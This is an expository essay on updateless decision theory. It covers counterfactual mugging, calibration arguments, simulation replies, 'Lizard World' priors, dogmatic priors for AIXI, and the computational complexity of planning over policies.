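The separation has a precedent in the philosophy of choice over time. Edward McClennen contrasted two ways of dealing with a plan that a person will later want to abandon. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and settles for the best plan that she will actually carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it. If Omega announced the game before the toss, a sophisticated agent would spend up to $4,950 on a contract that forced it to pay, whereas a resolute agent would pay without one. Both would know how the coin had landed. But resolute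 choice concerns plans that a person has actually made, and Nesov's agent made none, so if it is updateless, it follows the plan it would have made.

### Are acts and policies separate questions?

If the agent's beliefs are ordinary, perhaps it does not really disagree with the updateful agent. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a theory can evaluate many kinds of thing, including acts, characters, dispositions and sets of rules. Causal and evidential decision theory evaluate acts directly. On his reading, functional decision theory mostly identifies the best procedure for an agent to follow and then judges acts by whether they conform to it, so it is "not playing the same game". He compares this to rule-consequentialism in ethics, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by the rules.

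MacAskill instead applies causal decision theory to everything. The right act is the one with the best expected effects, and the same goes for the right disposition. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Betrayal can be the right act there while the right disposition is to cooperate, for example if other people can tell what sort of person someone is. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because a rational disposition can produce an irrational act.

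Cole Wyeth divides the subject further in *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory is the search for the best act, assuming the decision-maker is separate from the rest of the world. Policy theory allows for details of the policy to affect the world other than through the agent's acts, as they do when Omega can read the policy. Agent theory is the search for the best agent to build, given that the agent is part of the world. Wyeth thinks arguments over whether causal or evidential theory is better often compare answers to different problems. According to Abram Demski, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds the similar view that UDT applies the evidential standard to policies, while evidential theory applies it to acts.

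This reconciliation explains some disagreements, but not the one over the mugging. Suppose an agent that has seen tails ranks whole policies by its posterior. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. UDT1, Dai's first version, ranks single acts by the prior, and it pays. Whether an agent pays therefore depends on whether it uses the prior or the posterior, not on whether it ranks acts or policies.

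MacAskill's proposal must also specify when dispositions are evaluated. A disposition to pay is worth having before the toss but only costs money afterward. Someone who expected such offers could have reason to acquire the disposition early in life, but an agent that first hears of the game after the coin lands tails has no causal reason to acquire it.

Wyeth accepts this kind of limit in a later essay, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He proposes that an agent use everything it currently knows to choose policies for the future, and expects such an agent to succeed in predictor problems to the extent that it anticipated them. It would commit to paying if it thought of the mugging in advance, and would refuse to pay if it hadn't. Wyeth accepts this because he regards a prior as a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality. He also observes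 that people who debate which policy an agent should have use all their current knowledge to choose.

### Demski's objection to the truce

Demski argued in 2026 that the two camps are answering the same question, because a decision theory has to be tested on more than a single moment of choice. He calls such a moment a decision-point, which consists of an agent's current probabilities and utilities and the acts open to it. A decision procedure takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem, in Demski's sense, takes a decision procedure and returns a course of events, which may depend partly on chance. It may run the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones. Two procedures can then be compared by how well each does on average in the same problem.

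With this definition, we can see that some procedures do not fit some problems, a defect that a decision-point alone can't reveal. Demski's example is the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that a third of people smoke, and that half of the smokers and 5% of the others have the lesion, so 20% of people have it. A causal agent that enjoys smoking will smoke whether or not it has the lesion. If everyone used its procedure, everyone would smoke, and 20% of smokers would have the lesion instead of 50%. The problem's statistics are therefore false for the agent that is supposed to rely on them. Demski thinks it is unfair to give a procedure a false description of its situation and then blame it for choosing badly.

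He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what really happens when that procedure is used, and he offers two ways to make this exact:

- **Observation calibration.** When the problem consults the procedure about an observation o, the beliefs it supplies must equal the true probabilities given that o occurs.
- **Subjective-state calibration.** The beliefs it supplies must equal the true probabilities given that the problem consults the procedure with those beliefs at all, whether in reality or in a hypothetical.

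Suppose the mugging is run 1,000 times and the coin lands tails in 500 of them. In those 500, Omega asks the agent for the money. In the other 500, Omega finds out what the agent would have done by telling the agent's decision procedure that the coin landed tails and asking it the same question. Omega makes the real request only when the coin landed tails, so certainty of tails is observation-calibrated, and the problem is a fair test. A procedure that updates and refuses averages $0 per run, and one that pays averages $4,950.

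But Omega asks the procedure the question in all 1,000 runs, and the coin landed heads in half of them. By the standard of subjective-state calibration, certainty of tails is a mistake. The agent should believe only that it seems to see tails, and should give heads a probability of one half. An updateful agent with these beliefs expects 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 from paying, so it also pays.

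Demski leans toward observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems. A technique called superconditioning can treat almost any change of belief as ordinary conditionalization on a larger set of possibilities, provided that no probability rises from zero. This turns essentially any subjective-state-calibrated problem into an observation-calibrated one. The reverse conversion seems to require limits on what predictors may do. Subjective-state calibration also makes the agent's beliefs sensitive to idle hypotheticals. If Omega merely imagined asking for the money on heads and ignored the answer, the agent would still have to allow for being in Omega's imagination. Demski admits that the two standards may be equally general. He concludes that paying Omega is simply better than refusing if observation calibration is the better standard and average performance is the test.

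Demski acknowledges that this conclusion has a drawback. Causal and evidential agents can choose from their current beliefs, with some causal information in the first case, but an updateless agent also needs its prior. In the formula above, it needs P(h) and the stakes in the other branches, and it can't recover either from its certainty of tails. UDT therefore defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. One remedy Demski suggests is to give the agent both its prior and its posterior at each decision-point, which would make the separation of belief from standpoint part of the definition.

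The updateful side could reply in two ways. First, it could reject the requirement that an agent's beliefs about its own behavior be accurate. David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, would reject it because he held that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and may not know themselves well. Demski answers that nobody designs an agent with such flaws on purpose, and that an agent should learn about its own behavior over time. He concedes that real agents are often badly mistaken and treats calibration as a stand-in for a fuller theory of learning. Second, MacAskill could reply that average performance is a test of procedures, and he has already granted that procedures and acts may deserve different verdicts. Demski's definition makes the updateless standard precise, but someone who thinks that only the actual branch matters when judging an act has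 no reason to average over runs.

Demski therefore adds an argument based on what an agent in nature is, which is a collection of parts and decisions that serve common purposes, as a shark's skin and heart do. Good advice to an agent should not set these parts and decisions against each other. He offers a possible test, under which a decision procedure fails if some change to it would be better from the standpoint of every decision-point involved. Consider a two-sided mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. A causal agent fails the test because it refuses on both sides and gets nothing, when paying on both would leave it $9,900 better off either way. Refusing in the original mugging does not fail the test, because the only decision-point is after tails and paying looks worse from there. Demski's tentative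 view leaves room for an agent that refuses because it cares about money in the real world and treats how the coin landed as part of what it cares about.

### The agent that may be a simulation

Subjective-state calibration is a general form of the reply that the agent may be the predictor's simulation. The updateless formula gives the same result if the agent describes its history as "I seem to see tails". In every run, either the real agent or the simulated one has that experience, so P(h) is 1 and the odds factor is zero. The $10,000 moves from the cross-branch term to the posterior expected utility, which becomes $4,950. An agent that uses this description must not add the heads branch again.

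Whether this reply works depends on how the predictor makes its prediction. Wyeth says that he would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem because he sees a 50% chance that he is in a simulation, and that he would take both if he knew he was not. He adds that this reasoning would no longer apply if Omega, the predictor, could read his neurons directly. MacAskill imagines a predictor that relies only on a tendency of Scots to take one box and the English to take two. This predictor does not simulate the agent, so the agent cannot be its simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as it does, including a bare prediction, but this is harder to believe than the original reply. The agent must also care what the real agent receives, since a simulation cannot spend the money itself.

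When a predictor is fallible, the agent needs the right rule for dividing its credence. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor tosses a coin. On tails she simulates the agent, and on heads she decides at random whether to fill the large box, so she is right 75% of the time. If the agent assigns probability 1/2 to tails and splits it equally between being the simulation and being the real agent, it has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. If it instead gives equal credence to each of the three copies across both outcomes, the chance is 1/3.

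This difference in credence can change what a causal agent does. Suppose the small box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000. The policy of taking only the large box is worth $750,000, and taking both is worth $650,000. With a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, the agent expects to gain about $67,000 by leaving the small box, so it follows the better policy. With a credence of 1/4, it expects to lose $50,000 by leaving the small box, so it takes both.

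Even with the right credences, a causal agent may settle on a bad policy. Cooper and colleagues imagine a prisoner, Dorothea, whose twin Theodora reasons much as she does. Each can stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first decision, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both are silent, 5 if only Theodora is, 2 if neither is, and 0 if only Dorothea is. Each time Theodora decides, she behaves as though she runs three simulations of Dorothea and then, with probability 5/6, does what most of them did.

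There are then six simulated Dorotheas for every real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. With these beliefs, a causal Dorothea has no reason to depart from the policy she expects to follow if that policy is never to stay silent, or to stay silent about 36% or 88% of the time. The expected values of these policies are 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. The 88% policy is the best of all her policies and the 36% policy is the worst, yet if she expected to follow the worst, she would see no gain in changing her act. An updateless agent in her place compares the policies and stays silent about 88% of the time.

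## Can a fully updateless agent benefit from discovering which world it is in?

A fully updateless agent can sometimes benefit from finding out which world it is in, even though it always ranks its plans by its prior. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives an example.

Suppose engineers are about to switch on a very powerful machine that should give people what they value. The engineers have concluded that people value either rainbows or puppies, and they give each possibility a probability of one half. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows and nothing otherwise. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make, and nothing otherwise. The machine can tell which they value within three seconds of starting up.

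According to the complaint, an updateless machine will make rainbows whatever it sees, because under the prior rainbows are worth 50 and puppies only 45. But these are only two of its four policies. It can also make whichever thing people turn out to value, which is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95

The fourth policy, making whichever thing people don't value, is worth 0. The updateless machine therefore looks at the people around it and makes what they value. The observation is worth 95 − 50 = 45 to it, the same as to an updateful machine, because the problem is separable.

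### Values that reach into other worlds

In this example, rainbows matter only in the world where people value them. Demski also considers hypotheses about value without this limit, which he calls "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor. On the nosy rainbow hypothesis, people value the rainbows the machine would have made in the puppy world as much as those it makes in their own. The nosy puppy hypothesis is the same, but for puppies.

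| Policy | Values count only at home | Values count in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, which averages 100. Making what people value is still worth 100 in one case and 90 in the other, which averages 95. The updateless machine therefore makes rainbows even when it is certain that people value puppies.

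The result can hold even if values count only partly in the other world. If they count there at a fraction k of their home value, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + k), which exceeds 95 when k is above 0.9. The required fraction is smaller when the stakes are more unequal. For example, if puppies were worth only 20 to people who value them, any k above 0.2 would be enough.

Demski explains that the value of one world could depend on rainbows in another because a world can contain facts about what would have happened elsewhere. For example, someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. Mathematics alone may be enough, because its truths include good descriptions of both worlds. Anyone who cares what happens in the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules) in the abstract, and not just on actual screens, already has values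 of this kind. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, so he is unwilling to give such hypotheses zero probability.

One of Demski's readers replied that the machine is right. If people care equally about both worlds whatever they value, there is no point in finding out which world is actual, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the 50% is the best description of what people want. But if people have definite values and the 50% only expresses the engineers' ignorance of them, he thinks always making rainbows risks a catastrophe that the machine could easily have avoided. Both views are consistent with the arithmetic. Always making rainbows yields 200 or 0, while the other policy yields 100 or 90, and a person who rejects the gamble objects to judging this choice by expected utility under the engineers' prior.

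Beliefs can have the same effect as nosy values. Omega might live in the puppy world, simulate what the machine would have done in the rainbow world, and create or destroy puppies accordingly. Then the machine's behavior in the rainbow world would matter to people in the puppy world, even if they cared only about their own puppies. This cross-branch effect, like the one in the counterfactual mugging, makes the problem inseparable.

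### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* begins with a mugging that repeats every week forever. Omega asks the agent for $100 because its coin landed tails, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks again, explaining that it is still relying on the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

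Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, that each dollar is worth as much as the last, and that later weeks count for somewhat less, so the totals stay finite. Under the prior, paying in any week has an expected value of $4,950 before discounting, so an updateless agent pays every time. After 50 years it has handed over about $260,000 and received nothing. Demski expects many people who would pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week. For anyone who doesn't, he suggests a version in which Omega uses a binary digit of π, so the other outcome was never possible.

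Several readers saw no new difficulty. Wei Dai thought UDT handled the case well. Another reader compared it to a single mugging in which Omega asks for payment in instalments, and a third pointed out that the agent learns nothing relevant after the first week. Demski later granted that the example only convinces people who already share his intuition. The readers seem to be right that repetition adds little. The prior probability of the tails branch is still one half in the thousandth week, so the agent has no more reason to stop paying then than it had to refuse at the start.

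Fresh tosses give a different result. Suppose Omega tosses the coin again each week, and that the agent gives equal prior probability to a fair coin and a coin with two tails. On heads, Omega pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails that week, given the same earlier tosses. The first n tosses have all been tails, and so is the next one. Under the prior, a policy of paying this time is worth

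0.5 × (1/2)<sup>n</sup> × $4,950 − 0.5 × $100

more than a policy of refusing. This is positive if n is 5 or less and negative if n is 6 or more. The agent therefore pays for the first six tails and refuses from the seventh onwards. If heads ever comes up, it knows the coin is fair and pays from then on.

This agent learned something about Omega's coin and profited from it while still ranking policies by its prior. The reward at stake in the seventh week exists only in branches where the first six tosses were also tails. If the coin is fair, those branches were improbable, so the evidence reduces the reward's weight along with the probability of the agent's own history. In Demski's version, the heads branch splits off before the first payment, so later evidence doesn't reduce its weight. Cross-branch effects therefore don't prevent learning if they reach only branches that share the agent's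 evidence.

### Lizard World

Demski's second case is stronger. Suppose an agent initially assigns 50% probability to living on Earth and 50% to living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would, except in response to the lizards' own offer. The agent then finds itself on Earth, where no lizards are in charge, and meets Omega.

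Paying Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth, and refusing is worth the lizards' reward in Lizard World. The agent knows it will never meet a lizard, but it still refuses if the reward is large enough. The reward must exceed $4,950 if the two worlds have equal prior probability, or $490,050 if Lizard World has a prior probability of only 1%.

Lizard World resembles the story of No-mega, who pays agents that would refuse Omega, but Demski draws a more general conclusion from it. People say that UDT pays in the mugging because they take the agent's prior from the problem description, which mentions only Omega and a coin. To learn that it faced such a problem, a real agent would need a broad prior, such as the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate and more to those with shorter programs. Such a prior also gives some probability to worlds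 like the lizards'. Demski concludes that an updateless agent needs a broad prior to learn about its situation, but that this breadth can stop it from acting on what it has learned.

Lizards with Demski's tastes would do limited damage. In separable problems, an updateless agent already acts as an updateful one would, so it could please them without changing its behavior. It would lose only the benefits of being updateless. Lizards with other tastes could interfere with ordinary learning. In the lamp problem, following the signal had an expected utility of 8.16, and taking act *a* whatever the lamp showed had 6. Suppose the prior gives 1% probability to a world where lizards reward agents that would take *a* whatever the lamp showed. If the reward is above about 214, ignoring the lamp is the better policy. An agent that then sees a green light and no lizards still takes *a*, although in its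 own branch *b* has an expected utility of 8.4 and *a* only 3.

### Why improbable histories matter

When an updateful agent sees that it is on Earth, it assigns Lizard World a probability of zero and permanently stops counting the lizards' reward. An updateless agent continues to give the lizards their prior weight, while the probability of its own history shrinks with everything it observes.

Suppose Lizard World has a prior probability of 0.1% and Earth has the rest. On Earth, the agent watches a fair coin land n times and then chooses whether to do what the lizards would like. Doing so costs it s. Let r be the amount by which this one prescription, for this one sequence of tosses, increases the lizards' reward. Under the prior, pleasing the lizards is better if

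0.001 × r > 0.999 × s / 2<sup>n</sup>

If r is 1, the agent will sacrifice about 0.001 before any tosses, about 1 after ten, and about 1,050 after twenty. The sacrifice grows because any particular sequence of twenty tosses had a prior probability of about one in a million. This is the odds factor from the formula for an agent that updates its beliefs but decides from its prior.

The tosses have nothing to do with lizards, and any detailed experience has the same effect. A few minutes of ordinary life contain far more detail than twenty tosses. An updateless agent could therefore give less and less relative weight to what happens in its own branch merely because it has seen more. Whether it does depends on r, which the calculation held fixed as the tosses went on.

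### Rewards for single acts and for whole policies

Suppose the lizards have at most 2,000 to give, which is worth 2 under the prior. After twenty tosses there are 1,048,576 possible histories, and the agent's policy must include an act for each.

The lizards might reward the agent in proportion to the number of histories in which it would please them. Each history then accounts for about 0.0019 of the reward. With more tosses, this share shrinks at the same rate as the probability of each history, so the two changes cancel. The agent pleases the lizards only where it would lose less than about 2 by doing so, and this limit is the same after twenty tosses as after none.

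The lizards might instead give the whole 2,000 only to an agent that would please them in every history, so a single lapse would forfeit all of it. If the agent's policy pleases them in every other history, the agent will accept a loss of up to about 2.1 million to please them in its own history too.

The lizards still can't impose losses of that size in every history. If the agent lost more than about 2 on average over all the histories by pleasing them, it would do better to ignore them from the start, so they can impose large losses only in histories that were improbable under the prior. Suppose the agent loses nothing by pleasing them in most histories but loses 1,000 in one of them. Under the prior, avoiding this loss is worth less than 0.001 and the reward is worth 2, so the agent's policy is to accept the loss. If it turns out to be in that history, it gives up 1,000 for lizards it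 knows don't exist. If the lizards had rewarded it by the share, it would have kept the 1,000.

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) gives a general way to make this comparison. The "influence" of a history on an event is how much changing the agent's act in that history changes the event's probability. Roughly, if a history's probability is larger than its influence on early events, the agent will mostly do what is good in that history. If the influence is larger, the agent will mostly do what makes those early events go well.

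Diffractor then looks at problems in which the influence of each prescription doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. In these problems, the influences on any one event can't add up to more than 1, because otherwise some policy would push the event's probability above 1 or below 0. The probabilities of all the histories whose influence on the event is larger than their own probability must therefore add up to less than 1. So the agent can expect to find itself in such a history less than once on average, however long it lives. But an agent whose experience was very improbable under its prior might go on deferring to its early self forever.

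A reward that scales with the share of cases in which the agent pays fits Diffractor's condition. An all-or-nothing reward doesn't, because following each prescription matters only if the agent also follows all the others. For Diffractor, the classic trap for UDT is an environment that rewards one policy and harshly punishes any deviation. No amount of data gets the agent out of this trap, because at every point it still calculates that deviating would have made things go badly at the start.

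### Do opposite lizards cancel out?

A reader of Demski's essay objected that lizards would rarely change what the agent does, because for every world that rewards some behaviour, a broad prior will contain another that punishes it. The agent would act differently only if one group of worlds outweighed the other.

Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. He now claimed that an agent whose prior wasn't designed to avoid the problem would probably face many situations where other possible worlds influence its actions more than its knowledge of its own world does.

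Cancellation helps less than it seems to because each individual history is so improbable. Suppose lizards with a prior probability of 0.1% give 2,000 for a certain policy, and anti-lizards with a prior probability of 0.09% take 2,000 away for it. Nine-tenths of the effect cancels, so the agent will now give up at most about 0.2 on average to follow the policy. But a particular history of twenty tosses has a probability of only about one in a million, so the agent would still give up as much as about 210,000 in its own history. Lizards and anti-lizards would have to balance to within about one part in a million to become negligible there.

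The objection is stronger against the claim that the agent would obey arbitrary lizards in everything. A preference that remains after cancellation has to be weighed against all the others in the prior, so it's hard to predict how the agent would behave, and therefore hard to rely on it.

### A mistaken prior

Cole Wyeth's objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* requires only a mistaken prior. Even an ordinary Bayesian agent may never learn that it was wrong if its prior is mistaken enough. But Wyeth expects that, in practice, agents with reasonable priors will come to hold similar beliefs as evidence comes in, so it doesn't matter much which prior they started with. Updateless agents lose this protection because they keep choosing by their priors after their beliefs have converged.

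For instance, suppose two agents meet Omega after the coin has landed tails. One began with a probability of 50% for heads and the other with 0.1%, but both are now certain of tails. The first pays because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 by its prior, while the second refuses because the same policy is worth about −$90 by its own. If the coin was fair, the second agent's prior was poor, but no observation of the coin will change the policy it chose using that prior.

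The problem gets worse the earlier the standpoint is. Wyeth asked many updateless theorists how far back an agent's imaginary commitments should go, and they disagreed. The view he considers strongest is that an agent should follow the commitments it would have made before it existed, in case someone reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. From that standpoint, the agent would know only what pure reason can establish about the universe. Wyeth expects this to massively amplify any error in the prior, and he doubts that any prior short of near-perfect knowledge would be safe.

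Wyeth is even more worried by the version of UDT in which the agent also keeps its early beliefs about mathematics. Such an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a sum. He says he would not build a robot like that or act that way himself.

In separable problems, however, a bad prior harms an updateless agent no more than it harms an updateful one. Wyeth's objection applies when the prior is wrong about cross-branch effects, meaning how likely the other branches were, who was predicting the agent in them, and what those predictors were offering. Evidence from the agent's own branch can't correct such a mistake's influence on its choices, unless the effects reach only branches that share the evidence.

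Agents that are not updateless by design can also face this danger. Wyeth concedes that his proposed alternative, an agent that chooses policies using its current knowledge, would have many of the same problems if it could rewrite itself without restriction, because it might start doing so as soon as it was created, when it knew almost nothing.

### Do ordinary Bayesians have the same problem?

Wei Dai asked Demski whether any of this was specific to UDT. A Bayesian who updates normally might start out confident that a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward him after death for not eating apples. He will avoid apples all his life, because nothing he sees will count against that belief. Dai couldn't see how this differed in principle from refusing Omega for the sake of a reward in another branch. He thought the solution in both cases was a reasonable prior, one that gives such gods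 a low probability. What makes a prior reasonable is a philosophical problem, and Dai wasn't convinced that it had much to do with learning.

A theorem in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) supports the first part of his reply. It concerns AIXI, an idealized updateful agent that Hutter defined earlier. AIXI starts with a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment, conditionalizes on everything it observes, and does whatever maximizes its expected future reward, with rewards between 0 and 1.

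Leike and Hutter take any computable policy and construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it. They add a "hell" environment to an ordinary universal prior and give it most of the weight. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, hell produces exactly the observations and rewards that the ordinary prior would predict. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. Following the policy therefore produces no evidence for or against hell, so hell's probability doesn't change.

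The construction gives hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.1, this probability is about 91%, and the expected reward from any deviation is at most about 0.09. The agent won't deviate as long as it expects the policy to earn an average reward above 0.1. It could spend its whole existence earning 0.2 when a different act would have earned it 1. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because fear of hell keeps the agent faithful to an arbitrary ideology.

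AIXI's trouble is that it explores too little, and Leike and Hutter note that an extra incentive to explore can reduce the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one method. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with chances equal to the posterior probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. With a 91% probability of hell, it would pick some other hypothesis about one time in eleven. It might then deviate, and any positive reward afterwards would prove that it was not in hell. (If it was in hell, the experiment would have cost it everything.)

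Exploration would not help an updateless agent with Lizard World, because the agent already knows that it is on Earth. Unlike the apple-avoider and AIXI, which are trapped by hypotheses that their evidence leaves open, an updateless agent can also be trapped by hypotheses that its evidence has refuted. This seems to be the difference in principle that Dai was asking for.

Demski made a similar point in his answer. He agreed that ordinary Bayesians have a problem with heavens and hells, but said that UDT has both that problem and one of its own, which is harder to fix. An updateful agent's belief in heaven or hell can change with the evidence, and its designers can correct its estimates of how valuable different acts are. Neither remedy lowers the prior weight of Lizard World, and the prior weight is the only one an updateless agent uses.

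Dai suggested a better prior. A prior favouring simple hypotheses might give the lizards negligible weight, because a world whose lizards care about Earth in particular takes a long description. Demski replied that the lizards might reward the same behaviour in many worlds, in which case their description needn't mention Earth. He admitted that if utilities are bounded, dividing the reward among those worlds could leave little for behaviour on Earth. But lizards that reward only agents who refuse muggings in every world would not have to divide their reward, which makes this another all-or-nothing reward for a whole policy.

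Wyeth concedes that a carefully constructed prior might work, perhaps one that makes almost every commitment look bad until the agent has become intelligent, but he doesn't know of one. Demski lists as an open problem whether a rich prior can avoid such traps and still let an updateless agent learn to do well in a broad class of situations that includes counterfactual muggings. His own remedies change either the prior or the rule that the agent never updates it. So although Dai's reply shows that updateful agents also need a good prior, an updateless agent needs a better one.

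### Good reasons and prior reasons

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an imagined critic who thinks an agent that refuses Omega because of the lizards has a good reason and has not failed to learn anything. On the critic's view, the agent has made the trade that its prior recommends, and someone who finds the trade absurd has a different prior.

Demski accepts this for anyone who trusts the prior, but he thinks decision problems make the prior too easy to trust. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is fair by stipulation, so an agent with a prior of one half can't be wrong about the odds. Nobody stipulates the probabilities of the worlds in a broad prior, and a gain that exists only according to the prior may not be a good reason to act.

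The critic answers that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality the agent can give. He cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein on agents that value possible beliefs by how useful they expect those beliefs to be in later decisions. Such an agent will generally rate its own current beliefs as the most valuable.

Demski objects that this holds only when the agent compares its beliefs with ones it can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's probabilities are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, even if she doesn't know what they are. She can think the same about the probabilities she will have next year. Formally, she trusts Bob about X if her probability for X, given that Bob's probability is y, is also y.

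The critic sees no problem here, because if Alice trusts Bob in this way, her prior already determines how she will respond when she learns his probabilities. She can treat them as one more observation in her policy, without replacing her prior. Demski replies that to plan for every set of beliefs she might come to trust, Alice would have to represent all of them within her current beliefs, which may not have room because the later beliefs may be as large or larger.

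## Can the best plan be worked out before the observations arrive?

An agent that plans for everything it might come to observe or believe needs memory to store the plan and time to compare it with the alternatives. In separable problems, it can find the best plan without comparing most of the possible plans, and it can save more work by waiting for the observations and updating on them. If predictors can respond to its plan as a whole, checking the plans one by one may be the fastest method.

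### Counting the policies

Suppose an agent chooses between two acts at every step and makes one of two possible observations between steps. The number of decision points doubles at each step, so five steps give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points. A policy picks one of two acts at each point, so there are 2<sup>31</sup> policies, or about 2.1 billion. Over ten steps there are 1,023 decision points and about 10<sup>308</sup> policies.

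With k acts, m possible observations and n steps,

number of policies = k<sup>(m<sup>n</sup> − 1)/(m − 1)</sup>

The exponent is the number of decision points, which itself grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the number of policies grows doubly exponentially. A computer that checked a billion policies a second would take about two seconds for five steps and nearly 300 years for six. For ten steps it would take about 10<sup>299</sup> seconds, while the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old. Even writing down a single policy soon becomes impractical, since a policy for 30 steps has over a billion entries.

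### Working backwards, or waiting

In a separable problem with five steps, the agent can start from the last step. It compares the two acts at each of the 16 final decision points, then at the eight points before those, and so on back to the first. This requires evaluating 62 acts, and a ten-step problem requires 2,046. If act *a* is better than act *b* at one final point, the agent can discard every policy that prescribes *b* there, which is half of the 2.1 billion, because separability means *a* is better at that point whatever the policy prescribes elsewhere.

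Updating saves more work. Suppose the commuter with the umbrella faces ten mornings, and each morning's choice affects only that morning. If she plans everything in advance, she has to settle 1,023 decision points, although she will reach only ten of them. If she instead updates on what she has seen before each decision, she settles only those ten and acts in the same way.

When early acts affect later payoffs, the agent may have to examine the whole tree to choose its first act correctly. It can reduce the work by considering only the current decision and the next two each time it acts. Over ten steps, it then examines at most 60 decision points, but it may miss consequences further ahead. It can also treat histories that lead to the same posterior as one.

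Saving computation gives an agent a reason to update, regardless of whether the prior or the posterior is the right standpoint.

### When every policy needs checking

Suppose a perfect predictor pays 1 to agents with one particular policy and nothing to anyone else. An agent whose policy differs from the rewarded one at a single decision point gets nothing, even if it never reaches that point. Working backwards doesn't help, because no act is better than another on its own.

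If the agent can only test policies and see what they earn, each failure rules out only the policy tested. Even when all but two have failed, the agent doesn't know which of the two earns the reward. On average, it has to test about half of the policies.

An agent that already knew the predictor's rule would not need to search, but someone would have had to put this knowledge into its prior. A prior that covers every possible rule of this kind must specify how the world would respond to each policy, so it needs at least as many numbers as there are policies. The updateless formula assumes that the agent already has its prior.

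### What is known about planning problems

Most environments are less perverse, and many have short descriptions. Computer scientists classify planning problems by how fast the effort of solving them grows with their size. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Four classes of problem matter here:

- **P**: a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time.
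- **NP**: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE**: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP**: a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

A problem is hard for a complexity class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete for the class if it is also in the class.

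| Planning problem | What counts as its size | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state of the world | List of states, probabilities and rewards | P-complete |
| One agent that sees nothing | The same list | NP-complete |
| One agent that sees the state imperfectly | The same list | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | The same list | NEXP-complete |
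| One agent that forgets nothing | The whole tree of histories | Polynomial time |
| One agent that forgets | The whole tree of histories | NP-hard |

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the results for agents that see all, none or part of the state. An agent that sees nothing needs only a list of acts, which a computer can check quickly. An agent that sees the state imperfectly, like the one listening for the tiger, needs a plan that branches. Its problem is separable, so it can work backwards through the tree, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem. With two possible observations at each of 40 steps, the tree has more than a trillion decision points, even if the list of states fits on a page.

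Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even an agent with unlimited time to prepare most likely can't follow the best policy if it has only polynomial memory and time once the observations start. This is because the finished plan may be too large to store, although some problems, including the tiger problem, have very compact plans.

The problem gets harder when several agents share a goal but can't share what they see. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; first presented in 2000) give the example of two robots pushing a box, which lose time if they stop to communicate. They proved that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete when there are two or more agents and fewer steps than states. This rules out a polynomial-time method without assuming any unproved conjecture. An exact method will most likely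 need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. A square floor has to be covered with a few types of tile, with rules about which types may lie next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random, shows one to each agent, and asks each to name a tile. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that break the rules for neighbouring squares. They can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole floor. A floor with 1,024 squares on each side has over a million squares, but the environment needs only 40 random bits to pick two of them, so a small decision problem can require solving a very large puzzle.

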